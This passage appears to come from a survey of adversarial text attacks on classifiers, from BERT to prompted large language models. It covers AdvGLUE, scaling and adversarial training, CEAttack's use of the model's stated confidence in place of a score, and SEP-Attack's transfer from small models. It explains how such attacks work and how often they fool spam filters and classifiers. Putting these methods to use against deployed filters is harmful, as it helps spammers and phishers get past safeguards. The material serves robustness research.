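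That argument doesn't apply to ordinary spam, where nobody is checking the text and noticing an error doesn't defeat the attack. Recipients can tell that a misspelt advertisement for cheap medicine is odd, but the spammer still earns money if one in many thousands buys something. He only needs a message that gets past the filter and that people can understand. Abuse likewise hurts its target even if a letter is missing. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* studies attacks of this kind, which use conspicuous bold type, colour and irregular capitals. It asks readers whether the text is still recognisably toxic, which is the right question for such attacks.

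Other attackers, such as writers of fake reviews and phishing emails, do need to go unnoticed. Dyrmishi and colleagues had such cases in mind when they argued that invalid or unnatural texts pose no relevant threat to systems whose output people read. They accept that different threats call for different standards and ask researchers to specify the system and attacker.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "imperceptible" in two senses. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that are imperceptible in appearance, such as small typos, from those imperceptible in meaning, such as synonym swaps. In a real attack, readers never see the original, so they can notice that a sentence is strange but not that its meaning has changed.

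A researcher testing whether a classifier understands text mainly needs the alterations to leave the correct label unchanged. Naturalness matters less, because a person can tell that "one of the dullest cinema i ve always observed" is a complaint, and a classifier that understands English should be able to as well. Chiang and Lee are stricter and consider ungrammatical or incomprehensible texts unsuitable for measuring a model's weaknesses, because such texts are not reasonable inputs. Hauser and colleagues say that a success rate of 10–20% with valid texts, carefully analysed, would be worth much more than 80–90% with nonsense.

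The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. In Morris and colleagues' test, TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of MR reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the label survives in 86% of cases, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 74%. If the average reader must also agree that the meaning is unchanged, and a grammar checker must find no new errors, the rate falls to 10.6%. The 74% is rough because it combines two studies with different texts and victim models. Still, a number near 74% better reflects how often BERT misclassifies clumsy but clear reviews, while 10.6% is closer to the risk from altered reviews that a careful editor would accept as faithful.

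## The same attacks on classifiers built from large language models

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier in two ways. The first is to replace the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token, with a classification head, a small layer that gives one score per label, and then train the model on labelled texts. BERT classifiers also have a classification head. The second is to leave the model unchanged and write a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls a model used this way a zero-shot classifier. The model answers in words, and the developer's program matches the answer to a label.

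HotFlip, trigger searches and TextFooler can be applied without fundamental changes to a large language model with a classification head. As with BERT, anyone with a copy can compute gradients, and the operator may return confidence scores. A prompted model on a commercial service usually returns only text, and Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) argue in *Confidence Elicitation* that score-based attacks on such services have become unrealistic. However, Jev, the commercial model that Liu, Wang and Xiao attacked in 2026, returns probabilities, and an attacker can compute gradients for any prompted model whose parameters are public.

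### AdvGLUE: a fixed set of attacked texts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, attacked texts from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. They kept the best results as a benchmark, AdvGLUE, so that developers could test a new model without running any attacks. The five tasks are SST-2 (the two-label version of SST), QQP (whether two questions have the same meaning) and three sentence-pair tasks, MNLI, RTE and QNLI.

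They ran five word-level attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger, a particle swarm attack that takes its words from HowNet, and CompAttack, their own white-box combination of these kinds of change. The victims were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A successful text then had to pass three filters:

1. It also had to fool the other two victims.
2. The attack could have changed at most 15% of its words.
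3. At least four of five crowd workers had to agree on its label, and that label had to be the original one.

The first two filters, both automatic, removed 60–80% of the texts. Of the texts that reached the workers, 30–40% failed because too few workers agreed, and another 20–30% failed because the workers chose a different label. For example, out of 1,000 successful texts, 300 might reach the workers and 120 might survive.

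According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the attacks' texts change the meaning or mislead human readers. The paper's figures don't support this, because most of the rejected texts failed an automatic filter before anyone read them. The filter may reject a valid text because it fools BERT but not RoBERTa. The workers rejected between half and 70% of the texts they saw, which is still a poor result for the attacks.

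The table shows success rates before and after filtering, averaged over the three victims.

| Attack | SST-2: before | SST-2: after | MNLI: before | MNLI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% |
| Particle swarm | 89.1% | 8.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| CompAttack | 31.9% | 4.0% | 68.6% | 3.1% |

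TextBugger did best of the five on every task except SST-2, where TextFooler was slightly ahead. Most of TextBugger's changes are misspellings, which people can still understand. On SST-2, before filtering, the workers agreed moderately about TextBugger's texts (kappa 0.50) and less about TextFooler's (0.20).

The finished test set has 4,978 texts, and about half come from word-level attacks. The rest are reworded sentences, texts with distractions such as a random web link, and examples that people wrote. The next table gives average scores on ordinary GLUE and on AdvGLUE, then accuracy on the texts from three of the attacks. It uses the large version of each model.

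| Model | Released | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0% | 32.0% | 45.2% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| ALBERT | 2019 | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% |
| T5 | 2019 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| ELECTRA | 2020 | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1% | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| DeBERTa | 2020 | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% |

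BERT and RoBERTa were bound to do badly, since the filters kept only texts that fooled both types of model. ELECTRA was not used to select the texts. It had the best GLUE score in the table but scored lower than RoBERTa on them, so accuracy on ordinary texts was a poor predictor of robustness.

Special training methods helped little. The best of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

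These 2021 scores are the newest found. A search of papers from mid-2025 onwards found none for later models, although earlier papers may contain some. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret because the texts are fixed and target BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't test a newer model's own weaknesses. Part of the benchmark is also public and could have been in the newer model's training data.

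### Whether a larger classifier is harder to fool

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the victim model while keeping its design as constant as possible. They put classification heads on ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia classifiers range from about a fifteenth to about 100 times the size of the BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked.

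The classifiers learned up to six two-label tasks. Four were spam detection, IMDB reviews, and two tasks, Helpful and Harmless, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The other two were artificial: checking whether two passwords match, and whether the first of two words is longer.

All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens, and tries new ones until the label changes or the budget runs out.
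- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them in the same way as the search for universal triggers. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on every text, which makes it stronger than a universal trigger.
- BEAST needs no gradients from the victim. It builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping seven versions, trying seven continuations of each and keeping the best seven of the resulting 49.

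Howe and colleagues checked by hand that the added tokens left the correct label unchanged in a random sample. The design of the two artificial tasks guarantees that the label stays the same.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues varied the attack's strength by task to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%, so the results show how robustness changes with size, but not which task is easiest to attack.

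For every model size, the attack's success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used. Larger models also take more computation to attack, if only because each query does.

### Adversarial training at scale

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

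This is a far larger gain than Jin and colleagues got from retraining BERT on TextFooler's texts. The attacks were generated anew for each version of the model, as HotFlip's training examples were, and this probably helped. The task is also narrower, since the classifier only has to learn to ignore odd tokens at the end of a text.

The position of the tokens mattered. When the attacker inserted them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their new robustness and small models kept less. When the attacker put them at the front, no model was reliably protected. Wallace and colleagues put their triggers at the front, so a classifier trained only against tokens added at the end could still be vulnerable to them.

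Training against GCG also protected models from BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens gave small models some protection from GCG but helped large ones less.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round costs more. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam texts after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. The relationship has roughly this form:

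attack cost ∝ (training cost)ˢ, with s < 1

If the exponent s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The exponent was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. But with the same training compute, larger models tended to take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

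The defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker needs computation for every text, so the two amounts are not directly comparable. On spam, attacks that each used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as one attack cut their success rate to under 10%. That training is well worth the computation against a spammer who needs a new text for every message, but less so against someone who needs only one text to get through.

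### Asking the model how sure it is

Formento and colleagues found that an attacker isn't limited to a label-only search when a prompted classifier returns only text. They prompted the model for a confidence rating and used it in place of a score.

Their attack, CEAttack, first prompts the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for a film review. A second prompt asks for a confidence in each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess earns its label one point, plus one to five points for the confidence. With α_c as the total for label c, the score is:

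score(c) = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

Suppose there are only three guesses: positive (High), positive (Medium) and negative (Low). They earn 5, 4 and 3 points, so the score for positive is 9/12, or 0.75, ignoring a small constant that the method adds. After the attacker replaces a word, the guesses are positive (Medium), positive (Low) and negative (Medium), and the score falls to 7/11, or 0.64. The label is still positive, but the attacker can tell from the lower score that the replacement helped.

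The rest of CEAttack resembles TextFooler. It chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the counter-fitted embedding space, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the score. It also requires the same minimum sentence similarity as TextAttack's version of TextFooler.

Formento and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 500 texts per dataset. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that need background knowledge, such as whether humans would die out without chlorophyll. SSPAttack and TextHoaxer are label-only attacks.

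| Victim | Dataset | Accuracy before | TextHoaxer: success | SSPAttack: success | CEAttack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG's News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AG's News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
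| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

CEAttack had the highest success rate in every row, though its lead for Mistral on SST-2 was under two percentage points. Another baseline, which prompted the model to replace words in its own input with synonyms, never succeeded on more than 4% of texts.

The high rates on StrategyQA are little guide to how strong the attack is. The models answered only 60% of the questions correctly before the attack, and guessing would get about half, so many of their correct answers were probably easy to change. Their stated confidence was also a weak guide to whether they were right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama's confidence scored 0.66 on StrategyQA and 0.97 on SST-2.

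The prompt may also have made the victim models less accurate, because a model asked for a list of 20 guesses may classify worse than one asked for a single answer. In the tests in *SEP-Attack*, the same Llama model classified 81.6% of AG's News items correctly, 20 percentage points more than here.

CEAttack's successful attacks on Llama's SST-2 answers took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. But when failed attacks are included, CEAttack used more queries per text than SSPAttack, averaging 22 compared with 11.

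When CEAttack first ranked the words by deleting each one, as TextFooler does, its success rate on SST-2 rose from 19.7% to 28.3% against Llama and from 17.9% to 23.0% against Mistral. This version is close to TextFooler, but uses the confidence the model states instead of its real scores. A simpler version, which asked the model for one guess and a confidence between 0 and 1, reached 16.7% against Llama on SST-2, well above the label-only attacks. On StrategyQA it reached 25.9%, less than SSPAttack.

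GPT-4o was harder to fool than Llama. With 20 synonyms per word, CEAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on 14.6% of SST-2 texts, 9.2% of AG's News items and 29.7% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 25.9%, 24.6% and 60.0% against Llama. A stronger version, with word ranking, 50 synonyms per word and up to 20 replacements in a news item, reached 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8% against GPT-4o. On AG's News, each success took 412 queries. SSPAttack reached 5.3%, 1.1% and 20.0%.

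Formento and colleagues judged the altered texts by automatic measures, and their examples have the usual faults of synonym attacks. "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" became "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly" because the attack replaced the verb "miss" with a synonym for the noun. The headline no longer makes sense, but a reader would still file the story under Sport, so the model's new label, World, is a mistake. In a film review, "a refreshingly serious look" became "a blithely serious heed". This removes the praise, so the model's switch to negative is easier to defend.

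An operator could look for users who send many near-identical texts or keep asking for confidence ratings. Formento and colleagues advise letting models continue to state their confidence, because honest users need it to decide when to trust an answer.

### Texts built on smaller models

An attacker can also avoid searching on the large model. SEP-Attack uses a group of small classifiers to build its adversarial texts, then submits at most ten versions of each to the victim model. Two differences from TextFooler should help its texts transfer. It changes more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words where the changes contribute least. It also prefers texts that still fool the small classifiers after a few more synonyms are swapped. Such texts should lie further inside the wrong region than TextFooler's, which stop just across the decision boundary.

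The table gives success rates from 2026, with a perturbation limit of 0.15, presumably 15% of the words. The TextFooler column reports an earlier method that runs TextFooler on a group of classifiers and submits the results. The BERT row shows the same attacks on an older victim model.

| Victim | AG's News: TextFooler | AG's News: SEP-Attack | Yelp: TextFooler | Yelp: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
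| BERT | 12.7% | 58.8% | 27.5% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3% | 38.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 41.6% | 16.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 64.4% |

The large models resisted SEP-Attack better than BERT did, but it still fooled them on about two-thirds of Yelp reviews without using gradients, scores or a long series of queries. Yelp reviews were probably easier to attack because they are longer. Fifteen percent of an average review is about 23 words, compared with six in a news item. Any change of label counts as a success, and changing 23 words creates many chances to alter the reviewer's meaning.

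### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no results for TextFooler, BERT-Attack or universal triggers on GPT-5 or any later model. Recent papers mostly run the old attacks on old models. For example, the models attacked in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, from 2025, had all been released by 2022. That paper also divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all test texts, including those the model had already got wrong. If an attack reduced a classifier's correct answers from 90 in 100 to 18, this formula would give a success rate of 72%, while the usual one would give 80%.

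In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on text with random typos. They altered 10% of the words, either replacing one letter with a neighbouring key's or swapping two adjacent letters. The task closest to classification is BoolQ, in which the model answers a yes/no question about a passage. The GPT rows are averages over BoolQ, two multiple-choice tasks and a set of maths problems.

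| Model | Tasks | Accuracy before | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BoolQ | 87.5% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | All four | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | All four | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | All four | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

These figures are falls in accuracy from accidental errors, not attack success rates. An attacker who tested many typos and kept the worst would presumably reduce accuracy further. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy when it reasoned before answering. The averages probably overstate the effect on classification, because the open models lost the most on maths problems and the least on BoolQ in most cases. The accuracy of one model with 70 billion parameters stayed steady on BoolQ.

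Typos split words into unusual pieces, as they do with BERT, and Zhu and colleagues found that the model then gives those pieces too much weight. Adding fillers such as "um", which leave the other words intact, had almost no effect. Spell-checking and asking a model to repair the text did not consistently restore accuracy.

GPT-5 has also faced a deliberate attack that rewrites texts instead of replacing single words. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote maths problems to look like programming tasks, and the model under attack had to identify the kind of request. GPT-5 was right on 98% of texts with altered vocabulary, 98% with altered structure and 64% that imitated another genre. The smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 93%, 64% and 34%. The rewritten problems were meant to remain recognisable to a person as maths, but a maths problem presented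 as a coding job is arguably both, so some of the errors on the genre imitations may be defensible.
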